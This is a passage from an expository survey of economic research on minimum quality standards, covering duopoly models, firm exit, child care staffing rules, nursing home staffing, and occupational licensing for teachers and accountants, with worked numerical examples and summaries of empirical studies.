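*Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) shows that a mild floor lowers total welfare when two firms compete on quantity. In Pezzino's version of the numbers, this happens even though quality rises. Raising the floor by 0.01 leads the better firm to improve by 0.0004, and the sales-weighted average rises by 0.003. Buyers gain 0.0010, but the firms lose 0.0014. Here it is the weaker firm that would lower its quality if its rival improved, and the floor prevents that.

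A government that cares about harm to outsiders might accept this loss. *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) adds pollution to Valletti's model and finds that the government sets a binding floor if the harm from pollution counts for enough. A floor can also make it harder for firms to collude, and *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) shows that this gain may outweigh the welfare loss in Valletti's model.

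### Research that can fail

In all of these models, a firm gets the quality it chooses. *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (McCannon, 2018) makes innovation uncertain in a market that otherwise resembles Ronnen's. The floor raises the expected quality of the worse product, but under reasonable conditions it lowers the expected quality of the better one, and average quality can fall. McCannon's explanation is that regulation can discourage entrepreneurs from innovating.

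Ronnen's formulas show how uncertainty about research success could reverse the leader's response to a floor. Suppose research either produces a product of quality 0.25 or produces nothing, and spending more only improves the odds. If the rival's quality is 0.048, success brings in revenue of 0.0557. If a floor raises the rival's quality to 0.08, success brings in 0.0502, about 10 per cent less, so the firm spends less on research and succeeds less often. Ronnen's leader also earns less after the floor, but it can regain some of its lead by aiming for higher quality, which this firm cannot do because its target is fixed.

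### Lower quality before the floor arrives

Firms usually know that a rule is coming. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell find that a quality leader can get a weaker floor by committing to a quality level before the rule is written. They conclude that long delays in writing a rule are dangerous, and they doubt that self-regulation by companies benefits society.

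In Ronnen's market, a tighter floor also pushes the leader to improve. If the leader fixes its quality before the government sets the floor, that benefit is gone, so the government has less to gain from being strict. This is part of the reason early commitment leads to a weaker floor. Because the effect is on the floor, a leader's visibly good product is not evidence against it.

Governments can also lead firms to hold back quality by basing a future floor on what firms sell today. For energy-using products, Japan's Top Runner programme requires every producer to later match the most efficient model now on the market. The leading firm then has a reason to offer lower quality than it could, because its rivals will have to match whatever it sells now, which would shrink its lead.

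Michaelis and Ziesemer (2020), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Benchmarking in Differentiated Duopoly*, calculate the effect over two periods. The floor applies only in the second period, when it equals either the leader's first-period quality or the midpoint between the two firms' qualities. Every buyer buys one unit, higher quality makes each unit more expensive to produce, and firms discount second-period profit by 10 per cent. The averages in the table use the model's market shares.

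| | Better product | Worse product | Sales-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor in either period | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Floor from the leader's quality, first period | 0.859 | 0.286 | 0.641 |
| Floor from the leader's quality, second period | 1.286 | 0.859 | 0.981 |
| Floor from the midpoint, first period | 0.890 | 0.368 | 0.671 |
| Floor from the midpoint, second period | 1.210 | 0.629 | 0.854 |

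When the leader's own product sets the floor, the leader cuts its quality by 24 per cent in the first period, and average quality falls by 15 per cent. In the second period, the average is 31 per cent higher than with no rule. Qualities are complements in this model, so the weaker firm also lowers its quality at first, and the leader moves ahead again once the floor binds.

The first-period loss is smaller when firms care less about the future. If they value next period's profit at only half of this period's, the leader cuts quality to 1.036 instead of 0.859, and the later floor is stricter. The loss is also smaller when the leader has close rivals. With three firms and a 90 per cent weight on future profit, the leader cuts quality only from 0.938 to 0.905. If a government reset the floor repeatedly, the leader would have the same reason to hold back before each reset, so the gains in this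 two-period example are probably larger than a repeatedly reset floor would produce.

### Telling complements from substitutes

To see how a leader changes its quality when its rival is forced to improve, it is useful to study floors that bind the weaker firm and leave the leader well above them. A leader that only just meets the floor has no choice about improving. Average quality isn't enough to show the leader's response, because it also depends on the weaker firm's quality and on market shares.

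The comparison has to begin before anyone expected the rule. If the leader held back its quality to influence a coming floor, its quality will jump when the floor arrives, and a comparison that starts the month before will make the two firms' qualities look like complements. A similar market with no new floor can show what the leader would have done anyway. Governments often tighten floors when an industry is ready to improve, so an even better test is to see how the leader responds when the weaker firm improves for a reason unrelated to regulation, such as a cheaper component that only it can use.

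The leader's price doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it falls in both Ronnen's and Garella's examples. Customer numbers are more informative, since the leader gains buyers after the floor in Ronnen's example and loses them in Garella's. But in one of Ecchia and Lambertini's models, the leader improves its product while losing customers, so a loss of customers is only a hint of substitutes.

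A firm's spending on quality reflects its decision more directly than the quality it achieves does. In the worked examples, the leading firm spends 5 per cent more on quality after the floor in Ronnen's model and 12 per cent less in Garella's. When research results are uncertain, an observer should track spending across many projects or firms, because a single product's success or failure may be luck.

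Brand loyalty can also be measured by how many customers switch when one firm changes its price. In Garella's model, a firm that cuts its price by 0.05 while its rival's price stays the same gains 10 per cent of all buyers when *t* = 0.25, and 5 per cent when *t* = 0.5. In a market of this kind, a floor is more likely to lower average quality if customers switch easily and the leader already has most of them. Customers also switch easily in Ronnen's kind of market, where nobody prefers the worse product at the same price, but there the leader responds to a floor by improving its product. An observer therefore also has to find out whether products of equal quality would still sell above cost, for instance from the margins on similar models of rival brands.

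## What happens when firms leave the market

In most of the examples so far, every firm stays in business. A stricter floor can make a firm close, and average quality then depends on which firm closes, how the remaining firms respond and where the closed firm's customers go.

### Why the best firm may be the one that leaves

A firm leaves when the most it can earn while meeting the floor is less than it would save by closing. Money it has already spent, for example on finished research, doesn't affect the decision, because closing would not bring it back. So a floor may close few firms at first but leave fewer firms and products later, as existing firms stop replacing old products and new firms decide not to enter.

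A firm whose product is below the floor has to pay to improve it. That cost is hardest for small firms to bear if it doesn't depend on sales, as with a test that an AI developer must run once for each model. A firm already above the floor has no such cost, but its rivals' products are now closer in quality to its own, so it has to charge less. If its profit was already small, the lower price can put it out of business.

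Suppose three child care centres look after 50 children each, and each has fixed costs, such as rent, of $60 a day. The government then sets a quality floor of 5.

| Centre | Quality | Daily fee per child | Daily cost per child | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no floor | 3 | $10 | $8 | $40 |
| B, no floor | 6 | $14 | $10 | $140 |
| C, no floor | 9 | $17 | $15 | $40 |
| A, floor of 5 | 5 | $11 | $9.50 | $15 |
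| B, floor of 5 | 6 | $13 | $10 | $90 |
| C, floor of 5 | 9 | $16 | $15 | −$10 |

Centre C is the best of the three and was always well above the floor. But its care is expensive to provide, and once A improves, parents will pay only $16 for it, so C closes. B earns the most throughout, because its middling care costs little to provide and parents pay nearly as much for it as for C's. If C's children divide evenly between A and B, average quality falls from 6 to 5.5. If C had stayed open, the average would have risen to 6.67.

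### French exporters

A high-quality firm is at greater risk of being forced out of the market when buyers cannot see quality, because it has higher costs but cannot charge more. *Do Standards Improve the Quality of Traded Products?* (Disdier, Gaigné and Herghelegiu, 2018) models trade with this problem. Buyers know only the average quality of products from each country. A firm's cost per unit rises with its quality and falls with its productivity, and exporting has a fixed cost that is higher for better products. At each level of productivity, exporting therefore loses money above a certain quality, and only very efficient firms can afford to export very good products.

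A quality floor excludes every product below it, even those from efficient producers. Disdier and colleagues argue that competition among the remaining firms then becomes tougher, which drives out those with high prices. Efficient firms that make medium-quality products gain customers, while inefficient firms that make high-quality products leave. Because the market loses both low-quality and high-quality products, its average quality could rise or fall.

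The step about tougher competition is less secure than the rest. In the paper's demand equation, higher average quality raises sales by the same proportion for all of a country's exporters, and buyers' total spending is fixed. If every product came from one country, the surviving firms would divide the excluded firms' sales, and none would lose sales. In this model, an expensive exporter loses sales only if the floor helps other countries' products more.

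French export data fit the prediction. Disdier and colleagues matched French firms' 2011 exports outside the European Union with the number of public standards each destination country applied to each product. On average, a country had at least one standard for 53 per cent of products, and about five standards for each product it covered. Where a product faced more standards, efficient medium-quality firms were more likely to export it and sold more of it, while less efficient high-quality firms lost out. Average quality still rose for consumer goods such as food, drink and textiles.

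Disdier and colleagues had to infer quality from prices, assuming that of two equally productive firms, the one that charged more made the better product. Firms that charged more for other reasons would therefore be counted as high-quality, so the standards may have pushed out some firms that were merely expensive. The data also cover only one year of exports, so they cannot show what happened when a country introduced a standard, and they count standards without measuring how strict they are. A firm that stops selling to one country has not necessarily closed.

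### What the survivor does

Ronnen's two-firm market shows how a surviving firm behaves once it has no rival. The firms there have identical costs, and the worse one is the first to become unprofitable. It breaks even when its revenue, *HL*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)², equals its cost, *L*²/2. Meanwhile the better firm chooses its most profitable quality in reply. Writing *x* for *L*/*H*, the two conditions reduce to

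4*x*³ − 7*x*² + 13*x* − 4 = 0

which gives *x* = 0.364, *L* = 0.0962 and *H* = 0.2641. If the floor is any higher, the worse firm leaves.

The surviving firm now sells to everyone whose taste for quality is above its price divided by its quality, *s*. Its best price is *s*/2, at which half of the population buys, so its revenue is *s*/4. Revenue therefore rises with quality at a constant rate of 0.25, and the firm stops improving at a quality of 0.25, where cost rises at the same rate. Before the rival left, extra quality brought in slightly more revenue because it also widened the gap between the two products, so the firm's quality falls from 0.264 to 0.25 after the exit.

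| | No floor | Floor of 0.096, both firms | Floor of 0.097, one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product's quality | 0.2533 | 0.2640 | 0.2500 |
| Better product's price | 0.1077 | 0.0924 | 0.1250 |
| Worse product's quality | 0.0482 | 0.0960 | none |
| People buying something | 78.7% | 82.5% | 50% |
| Sales-weighted average quality | 0.1850 | 0.2080 | 0.2500 |
| Quality per potential buyer (going without = 0) | 0.1456 | 0.1716 | 0.1250 |
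| Buyers' total benefit, net of price | 0.0432 | 0.0581 | 0.0313 |
| Better firm's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0160 | 0.0313 |
| Total welfare | 0.0692 | 0.0741 | 0.0625 |

Average quality among buyers is 35 per cent higher than with no floor, yet everyone who bought before is worse off. Those who still buy pay 16 per cent more for a slightly worse product, and everyone who used to buy the cheaper product now buys nothing. Average quality across all potential buyers, including those who buy nothing, falls by 14 per cent. It would rise only if the people who stop buying found a substitute with quality above about 0.072, compared with 0.048 for the banned product.

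Each tightening of the floor up to 0.096 reduces the surviving firm's profit, but the next small increase drives out its rival and almost doubles that profit. An industry leader's attitude to a floor may therefore depend on whether it expects the floor to force its rival out.

Raising the floor further has no effect until it reaches 0.25, because the survivor already exceeds it. Above that, the survivor has to improve its quality, and it still sells to half the population. A floor of about 0.29 brings quality per potential buyer back to its level with no floor. With a single firm, total welfare peaks at 0.0703 when the floor is 0.375. That is slightly better than with no floor but worse than the 0.0741 that two firms achieve with a floor of 0.096. Above 0.5, the survivor can't cover its costs either, and nobody sells anything.

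### Using a floor against a rival

A floor can also drive out a firm that already meets it easily. In *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, Lutz uses the same market but gives the firms different costs. A foreign firm makes the better product, perhaps because it entered the market first, even though its quality costs are one and a half times the domestic firm's. On the scale used above, the foreign product's quality is 0.171 and the domestic product's is 0.043.

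The government sets a floor of 0.0855, half the quality of the foreign product. The domestic firm can no longer make money by selling the worse product, so it jumps to 0.25, the quality it would choose if it were the only seller. Quality costs the foreign firm too much for it to profit from a better product. It could profit only from a product with quality below about 0.07, which the floor forbids, so it leaves the market. Without the floor, the domestic firm could not have driven it out, because the foreign firm would have switched to that lower quality.

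Average quality among buyers rises from 0.128 to 0.25, but the share of people who buy falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Quality per potential buyer rises from 0.102 to 0.125 because the firm with the cheaper method now makes the top product. It fell when the two firms had equal costs. Lutz concludes that buyers as a group gain, but the paper's formula for their benefit gives a small fall, from 0.0319 to 0.0313. The country gains only because the domestic firm's profit rises from 0.0014 to 0.0313.

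The domestic firm's product was below the floor when the government set it. A firm that supports a rule its current product would fail is therefore not necessarily acting against its own interest.

The effect is hard to control, though. A floor just above 0.07 would stop the foreign firm from retreating to the bottom of the market but would let the domestic firm stay there, so the domestic firm could end up permanently making the worse product. If the foreign firm had the lower costs, the floor of 0.0855 would drive out the domestic firm instead. Lutz does not recommend the policy, and the paper gives a worked example, not a real case of a government doing this.

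### Child care centres

American child care provides some of the best evidence on exit. States set their own rules, parents rarely travel more than 15 miles, and centres open and close often. More than a third of the centres in Hotz and Xiao's data closed within five years.

Hotz and Xiao used about 150,000 records of centres from the federal census of service businesses for 1987, 1992 and 1997. They treated each postcode as a market, with three or four centres on average. They compared changes in the number of centres in states that altered their rules with changes elsewhere. This controls for permanent differences between states, such as more demanding parents, and for changes that affected the whole country.

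The rule they studied most closely limits the number of infants per carer, to 4.4 on average. Lowering the limit by one infant was associated with 0.37 fewer centres per postcode, or 10.8 per cent of the 1987 average and 9.2 per cent of the 1997 average. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 16 per cent of the 1997 average. Requiring one more year of education for a centre's director was associated with 3.2 to 3.8 per cent fewer centres.

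This is the effect of tightening an existing rule. In Hotz and Xiao's equation, the number of centres is almost the same with an infant limit of average strictness as with none, which fits the idea that a mild floor closes few firms.

In their *On-Line Appendix* (2010), Hotz and Xiao show that the effect on the number of centres varies with local income. Cutting the limit by one infant was associated with about 0.67 fewer centres in a very poor postcode and 0.25 more in a very rich one. They suggest that richer parents valued the assurance of quality enough to buy more care, while poorer parents mainly noticed the price.

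The number of centres fell both because fewer opened and because more closed. The estimated effects are too large to take literally, since together they would shrink the market by almost 30 per cent in five years, but both indicate a decline. The remaining centres did not hire more staff, so they must have taken fewer children or broken the new limit. Hotz and Xiao had no enrolment figures to tell which.

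### Whether the remaining centres were better

Hotz and Xiao measured quality by the share of centres accredited by the National Association for the Education of Young Children, whose requirements are well above any state's minimum. The share rose from 0.8 per cent in 1987 to 9.4 per cent in 1997. Cutting the infant limit by one raised the share by four to five percentage points.

Closures can explain only a small part of the rise in the accredited share. If a tenth of all centres had closed in 1997 and none had been accredited, the share would have risen by only one point. Most of the increase must have come from existing centres gaining accreditation or good new ones opening. This is consistent with Ronnen's prediction that better firms improve when a floor rises, although Hotz and Xiao could not test whether rivalry was the cause.

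Requiring directors to have an extra year of education had a different effect. It lowered the accredited share of centres by one to two percentage points and also reduced the number of centres.

The evidence is thin for Hotz and Xiao's conclusion that the gains in quality went mainly to richer areas. Compared with no limit, an average infant limit raised the accredited share by 1.8 points in very rich postcodes and lowered it by 0.9 points in very poor ones, but that gap is not statistically significant. Tightening an existing limit raised the share by about as much in poor areas as in rich ones.

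Chipty and Witte (1999), in *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, reach a less favourable conclusion about quality. They used firm-level data from a nationally representative sample of markets to study the average and the best quality in each. Floors made firms more likely to leave certain markets, and exit could lower both measures when very high standards drove out high-quality firms, as in the example of centre C. Where no firm left, a floor could raise both measures, and firms already above it sometimes improved too.

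### Why the results differ

Chipty and Witte observed markets at one point in time, so they compared states with strict rules to states with lax ones. If the two groups also differ in wages, incomes or other policies, the comparison reflects those differences too. Hotz and Xiao controlled for permanent differences between states, and their estimates often changed sign when they did.

The two studies also measure quality differently. Hotz and Xiao use accreditation, which is pass or fail, so they would miss a centre's drop from outstanding to very good if it stayed accredited. Chipty and Witte measured the best quality in each market and could detect such a drop. They also studied what happens when a standard is so high that good firms leave, whereas Hotz and Xiao estimated an average over all markets, and in most of those good firms may never have left. Both could therefore be right, with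 moderate floors raising the share of good centres and very strict ones removing some of the best.

Blau (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Child Care Regulations*, found neither effect. Blau had direct measurements of the quality of care, but only for centres in four states at a single point in time. States often set different rules for different age groups and jobs, and Blau used this variation to compare rules within the same state. Tougher rules had some effect on how centres staffed their rooms and little or none on price or quality. Like Hotz and Xiao's method, this one controls for permanent differences between states, but it misses the effects of closures because closed centres are not in the sample.

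None of these studies followed individual children. García Vázquez (2026), in *The equilibrium effects of state-mandated minimum staff-to-child ratios*, notes that market-wide evidence is hard to translate into effects on children's skills, and so leaves open which children gain and which lose.

### Children who moved to home care

When a centre closes or raises its fees, parents can turn to someone who looks after children at home. Herbst (2022), in *Child Care in the United States*, describes this part of the market as "lightly or entirely unregulated" and puts its workforce at 3.8 million people, many of them unpaid relatives and friends, compared with about one million teachers in centres.

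Hotz and Xiao had only state totals for childcare homes that reported business income to the tax authorities. In 1997 there were about 489,000 such homes, and their typical income suggested that each cared for three children. When states tightened staffing rules for centres, revenue per home rose most in richer areas, but the number of homes did not grow.

Hotz and Xiao attribute most of the extra revenue to additional children rather than higher fees. They reason that it costs little to start looking after children at home, so competition should keep fees down. But if starting is that easy, new homes should also have opened, and they did not, so some of the extra revenue may come from higher fees. The figures also leave out grandparents, babysitters and anyone who did not report their income, so the number of children who moved could be larger or smaller than the revenue suggests.

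Hotz and Xiao give two reasons to think that the move from centres to home care was bad for children. First, several studies find that three- and four-year-olds in centres develop stronger language and thinking skills than those who spend as much time in home care of comparable quality, and some find that the benefit is greatest for poor children. None of those studies assigned children to a type of care at random, so differences between families may explain part of the gap. Second, a home has only one carer, so each extra child means less attention for the others. Hotz and Xiao found no reliable evidence on how much that matters.

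### Later evidence on staffing rules

Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, repeated Hotz and Xiao's test with county data for 2011, 2014 and 2017. Stricter staffing rules were again associated with fewer centres, but the decrease was small and not statistically significant. It was largest among medium-sized providers (20 to 39 employees), particularly in low-income areas.

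This is a weak test because the rules changed little in those years. Only seven states and the District of Columbia changed their staffing ratios, by about 7 per cent on average, and three of them loosened the rule. In Hotz and Xiao's data, one fewer infant per carer is a 29 per cent change. If the effect they estimate is proportional to the size of the change, a 7 per cent tightening would close only a little over 2 per cent of centres, and a study with so few changes could easily miss that.

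The two studies also measure strictness differently. Lee and colleagues averaged the staffing rules for children of all ages. When Hotz and Xiao did the same in their main comparison, they also found no statistically significant effect on the number of centres. Their well-known figure of 9.2 to 10.8 per cent comes from the rule for infants, whose care needs the most staff.

Lee and colleagues also compared providers within ten miles of a state border. If strict rules raised costs more than they raised demand, providers should cluster on the lenient side. The researchers found little difference in the number of providers or employees across the border, except that employment in low-income areas was higher on the stricter side. But as they point out, if a rule requires more staff per child and the number of staff does not change, the centres are serving fewer children.

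The pandemic brought much larger changes in the rules. Between January and October 2020, 31 states changed their limits on class size and 18 changed their staffing ratios. Ali, Herbst and Makridis (2021), in *Minimum Quality Regulations and the Demand for Child Care Labor*, matched these changes to online job advertisements for child care teachers. Because a state could change the rule for toddlers but not the one for older children, they could compare age groups within the same state on the same day, which removes the effects of statewide events such as lockdowns.

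Where a state limited class sizes for the first time, centres posted 5.5 to 8.4 per cent fewer jobs a day. Where a state tightened an existing limit, hiring did not change. Hotz and Xiao found the reverse for infant limits, where tightening reduced the number of centres. The two studies measure different outcomes, and a centre can stop hiring long before it closes. Centres in states that already had a limit may also have had classes small enough to meet the new one. Tighter staffing ratios did reduce hiring, as they had reduced the number of centres in the earlier data.

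Ali and colleagues also found that after a state first limited class sizes, the share of mothers in the workforce fell by two percentage points among those whose youngest child was ten or under, relative to those whose youngest was 11 to 17. This is weaker evidence than the job advertisements, because school closures also affected parents of younger children most, and states that introduced class limits may have kept schools closed for longer. If the effect is real, some children who lost places in centres were looked after by their mothers instead of going to another centre or a carer's home.

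## Floors on inputs, hidden quality and weak enforcement

In the models so far, the floor applies to quality itself. Most real floors apply to an input, such as a teacher's university courses or the number of nurses on a ward, because a regulator can count these far more easily than it can judge how well the staff treated a patient. Staffing ratios in child care work the same way, as do AI laws that require a developer to publish a safety plan. A firm can comply fully with such a rule while spending less on something the rule does not cover.

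### Swapping nurses for aides

Suppose a nursing home has $72 a day to spend on each resident's care. An hour from a registered nurse costs $40, and an hour from an aide, who has much less training, costs $20. With *n* nurse hours and *a* aide hours, the quality of care is √(*na*), so each kind of staff is more useful when there is more of the other. Quality is highest when the home spends half the money on each, which buys 0.9 nurse hours and 1.8 aide hours and gives a quality of 1.27.

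The government now requires 3.2 hours of care per resident per day, from any mix of nurses and aides. With $72 per resident, the home can reach 3.2 hours only by replacing nurses with aides, which leaves 0.4 nurse hours and 2.8 aide hours. Care hours rise by 19 per cent, but quality falls by 17 per cent, to 1.06. To obey the rule and keep quality at 1.27, the home would have to spend $76.60. A home with $100 per resident already provides 3.75 hours, so the rule lowers quality only at the bottom of the market.

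Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, found this kind of swap in California and Ohio. After the states set minimum hours, total nursing hours per resident rose by 5 per cent on average, but homes used fewer professional nurses relative to aides and cut staff whom the rule did not count. Even so, inspectors reported fewer severe failings, and residents did better on some conditions that need intensive nursing. The extra hours therefore seem to have outweighed the weaker mix of staff, unlike in the example, where the home's budget could not grow. Matsudaira's 2014 study of the California rule found that staffing rose substantially in homes that had been short of staff, but their residents' health did not measurably improve.

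A third of California's nursing homes were still breaking the staffing rule three years after it took effect, according to an earlier finding by Chen cited in Chen and Serfes (2012), *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*. Another estimate was 27 per cent in 2003. Homes already close to the standard improved most, and the worst homes improved less. An average increase of 5 per cent is therefore compatible with little change among the worst homes, which a floor is meant to improve.

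In 2024 the US government adopted a national rule that would have made it harder to swap one kind of staff for another. It required at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site at all times. A federal court in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025, Congress blocked their enforcement in July 2025 until 2034, and the health department repealed them in December 2025. The staffing minimums never took effect, so nobody knows whether separate minimums for each kind of staff would have improved care, or whether homes would have saved on cleaning and food instead.

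### Licences for teachers

A licence sets a floor on a worker's training. In Leland's model of doctors, a floor brings better people into the profession because patients then pay higher fees. Public school teachers in America do not get a similar raise, because their pay depends on experience and degrees, not on how good they are or how hard the licence was to get.

*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) models that case. A person of quality *q*, between 0 and 1, could earn *q* in another job. Teaching pays everyone the same, but a licence costs higher-quality people less. In one example, pay is 2 and the licence costs 4*r*/(1 + *q*), where *r* is how strict the requirements are. People teach if pay minus the cost of the licence is at least *q*.

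When *r* is 0.52, people with quality between 0.09 and 0.91 teach. When *r* rises to 0.55, only those between 0.28 and 0.72 do. The weakest candidates leave because the licence has become too hard to be worth getting, and the strongest leave because they have good alternatives and a small extra burden puts them off. Average quality is 0.5 in both cases, but the share of people willing to teach falls from 96 to 63 per cent. A study that measured only average quality would show no effect from the stricter licence.

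Larsen and colleagues therefore looked at both ends of the range. They used a national survey of 26,280 teachers who started work between 1991 and 2007, and measured each teacher's quality by the average admission test score of students at the university the teacher attended. They also combined 37 kinds of licensing requirement into one index of strictness for every state and year. Requirements to take university courses in subjects such as English, maths and science dominate the index.

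They then compared changes in states that altered their requirements with changes in other states, as Hotz and Xiao did for child care. The table gives the effect on quality, in standard deviations, of a one-standard-deviation increase in strictness. These estimates come from the version that also controls for school funding, labour markets and politics. Only the figures with an asterisk are statistically significant.

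| New teachers | Bottom (10th percentile) | Average | Top (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.14* | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Elementary school | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Secondary school | +0.14* | +0.03 | −0.03 |

Among secondary school teachers, the bottom of the range rose, as the share from the least selective universities fell from ten percent to about eight. Neither the average nor the top clearly changed. Elementary schools may not have differed, because the margin of error on their estimate is wide enough to include the same effect.

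If states tightened their rules because teacher quality was already changing, that would undermine the comparison. But states with the same worries about teachers went in opposite directions. Kentucky and North Dakota became much stricter, while Arkansas, Florida and Georgia relaxed their rules. Larsen and colleagues found no sign that teacher quality was already on a different path in these states.

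The bigger limitation is the measure of quality, the selectivity of a teacher's university, which is itself an input. Larsen and colleagues cite several studies in which teachers with stronger academic records get better results from pupils, and others in which they do not. The findings show that strict coursework rules keep some academically weak people out of secondary school teaching, but not whether pupils learned more.

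### What pupils learned

Around 2000, Texas had too few teachers and relaxed its licensing rules. Training programmes no longer had to include practice teaching, and private companies could more easily certify teachers outside the traditional four-year university route (Saldana 2025, Texas Standard). By 2020, most newly certified teachers came through these alternative programmes.

Deneault and Riehl (2025), in *Should States Reduce Teacher Licensing Requirements?*, find that after Texas lowered its high floor, teachers from the for-profit programmes left the job sooner than conventionally trained ones, and their pupils made less progress. But schools had been able to go below the old floor by hiring uncertified teachers when they could not find enough licensed staff. Those teachers did worse still, and teachers from the for-profit programmes replaced many of them, so the net effect on pupils'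 achievement was zero.

Stricter entry tests can reduce the supply of teachers. From about 2013, states adopted at different times a demanding assessment called edTPA, in which trainee teachers submit evidence of their own teaching. Chung and Zou (2023), in *Teacher Licensing, Teacher Supply, and Student Achievement*, used these different dates to estimate its effects. The test reduced the number of prospective teachers, including at less selective universities and those with many minority students, and they found no evidence that it raised pupils' test scores. In a later summary, they add that some districts hired teachers on temporary licences instead. Law, Marks and Stern (2026), in *Teacher Testing Standards and the New Teacher Pipeline*, likewise conclude that the loss of supply is clear but the gain in quality is uncertain.

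### Accountants and other professions

American accountants must complete 150 hours of college credit to get a licence, compared with about 120 for an ordinary degree. States introduced this rule at different times, and Barrios (2019), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, compared accountants who qualified before and after it. Fewer people entered the profession, and those who qualified under the rule were no better on labour-market measures of quality or in their writing. The rule put off both strong and weak candidates, so average quality stayed about the same, as in the teachers' model with its fixed pay.

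This is typical of the research on licensing. Larsen and colleagues list nine earlier studies of various occupations, including Barrios's, and report that these generally found licensing either did not improve quality or lowered it. Among the exceptions they list, licensing midwives in the early 1900s reduced deaths among mothers, and studies of lawyers and financial advisers found, as theirs did, that stricter rules raised quality at the bottom of the range. Most studies that report no effect looked at an average or a single outcome, so they could have missed a change at the bottom.

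These studies compare licensed practitioners under strict rules with those under lenient ones, so they provide less evidence about the case Leland had in mind, a profession with no floor at all. The midwives come closest to that case, and there the floor did save lives.

### Floors that reassure buyers

When buyers cannot see quality, a floor can change what they expect from a product, and firms respond to that. In Garella's model of firms with loyal customers, a floor below both firms' quality has no effect on informed buyers. Garella then supposes that firm 2 is new to the market, and that buyers assign probability *μ* to its true quality and the rest to some low level. A floor above that low level rules out the worst case, so buyers expect higher quality from firm 2 even though it already exceeded the floor.

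In the earlier example where buyers care a good deal about brand (*t* = 0.5 and *α* = 2), with *μ* = 0.8 and the quality level that buyers fear set to zero, the established firm offers quality of 0.405 and the newcomer 0.105 when there is no floor. With a floor of 0.08, which both firms already exceed, the established firm cuts its quality to 0.400 because its rival is now more attractive to buyers. The newcomer improves only to 0.107. Sales-weighted average quality falls from 0.287 to 0.282. The unweighted mean also falls slightly, which a floor could not cause in this model if buyers were informed.

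The result changes when buyers are equally unsure about both firms. If they fear the same fixed low quality from each, a floor raises their expectations of both firms by the same amount. Everyone in this model buys one product or the other, so these increases cancel out and neither firm changes its quality. A floor does have an effect if it makes buyers' expectations respond more strongly to real quality. In Garella's example, buyers believe that a firm's attempt to improve its product could turn out well, as planned or badly, and that a bad result is worse the more ambitious the attempt. A floor that rules out bad results therefore gives firms more reason to be ambitious. With the example's numbers, the model's equations imply that both firms' quality rises from 0.11 to 0.26. Quality can fall under other beliefs, so Garella concludes that the effect has no general direction.

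Even with no change in expectations, a floor can affect firms' incentives before it binds. Garella (2004), in *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?*, finds that a floor just below the worst product on sale reduces the leader's incentive to invest in research that makes quality cheaper to produce. A likely reason is that in these markets a leader's improvement normally leads its rival to lower quality, which is part of the reward for the research, and the floor limits how far the rival can lower it.

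### Reassurance that brings in customers

Garella and Petrakis (2008), in *Minimum quality standards and consumers information*, reach a more favourable result for floors by letting total sales grow. In the working-paper version of their model (Garella and Petrakis, 2004), firms with identical costs sell partial substitutes, and people can buy some of each. For each product, a buyer has a probability *μ* of learning its true quality and otherwise assumes a low level, or the floor if that is higher. A floor makes uninformed buyers willing to pay more, so each firm sells more and spends more on quality. Firms still cut back on quality when a rival improves, but the growth in sales outweighs this effect.

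Suppose *μ* is one half, the products are halfway between unrelated and identical (*γ* = 0.5), the basic value of each product is 1, and pessimistic buyers assume a quality of zero. Both firms then offer a quality of 0.109. A floor of 0.10, which both already meet, raises their quality by 5 per cent, to 0.115. Prices and sales also rise by 5 per cent, and profits by 10 per cent. This could explain why producers sometimes ask for standards, as Californian kiwifruit growers did. Garella and Petrakis find that a floor also raises quality and profits when there are more than two firms, and that its effect on quality grows with the number of firms.

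Buyers' gains are less certain. Buyers who already knew the true quality of both products usually lose, by 3 per cent in this example, because they pay a higher price for a small improvement. Garella and Petrakis find that buyers as a group gain in over 90 per cent of the cases they consider, but they measure each buyer's benefit by the quality that buyer believes the product has. Buyers in the example gain 9 per cent on that measure, but lose nearly 2 per cent when benefit is measured by the quality they actually get. They lose because their pessimism about quality had kept prices down until the floor was introduced. Garella and Petrakis acknowledge having no clear result for consumers who later discover the true quality. Total welfare rises in the example on either measure, because the firms' gain exceeds any loss to buyers.

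### Inspections that make mistakes

All of these models assume that every firm complies. That is reasonable for a car's fuel economy, which a laboratory can measure, but much less so for care. Besides the nursing homes, Chen and Serfes cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of child care centres break rules such as the limit on group size, often by a wide margin.

Chen and Serfes take Ronnen's market and add an inspector who measures each firm's quality with some error. A firm whose measured quality is below the floor pays a fine of *k* for each point of the shortfall. For each point a firm raises its quality, it therefore saves, on average, about *k* times its probability of failing the inspection. The firm raises its quality until the extra revenue plus this saving equals the extra cost.

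In their numerical example, *k* is 0.002 and the inspector's error can be as large as 0.2 in either direction. The table adds the probability of failing, which follows from their assumptions about the error.

| Floor | Better firm's quality | Worse firm's quality | Ratio | Better firm fails | Worse firm fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2533 | 0.0482 | 5.251 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 0.25352 | 0.04932 | 5.141 | 3% | 72% |
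| 0.11 | 0.25355 | 0.04937 | 5.136 | 4% | 76% |
| 0.22 | 0.25420 | 0.04975 | 5.1098 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.23 | 0.25428 | 0.04976 | 5.1102 | 39% | over 99% |

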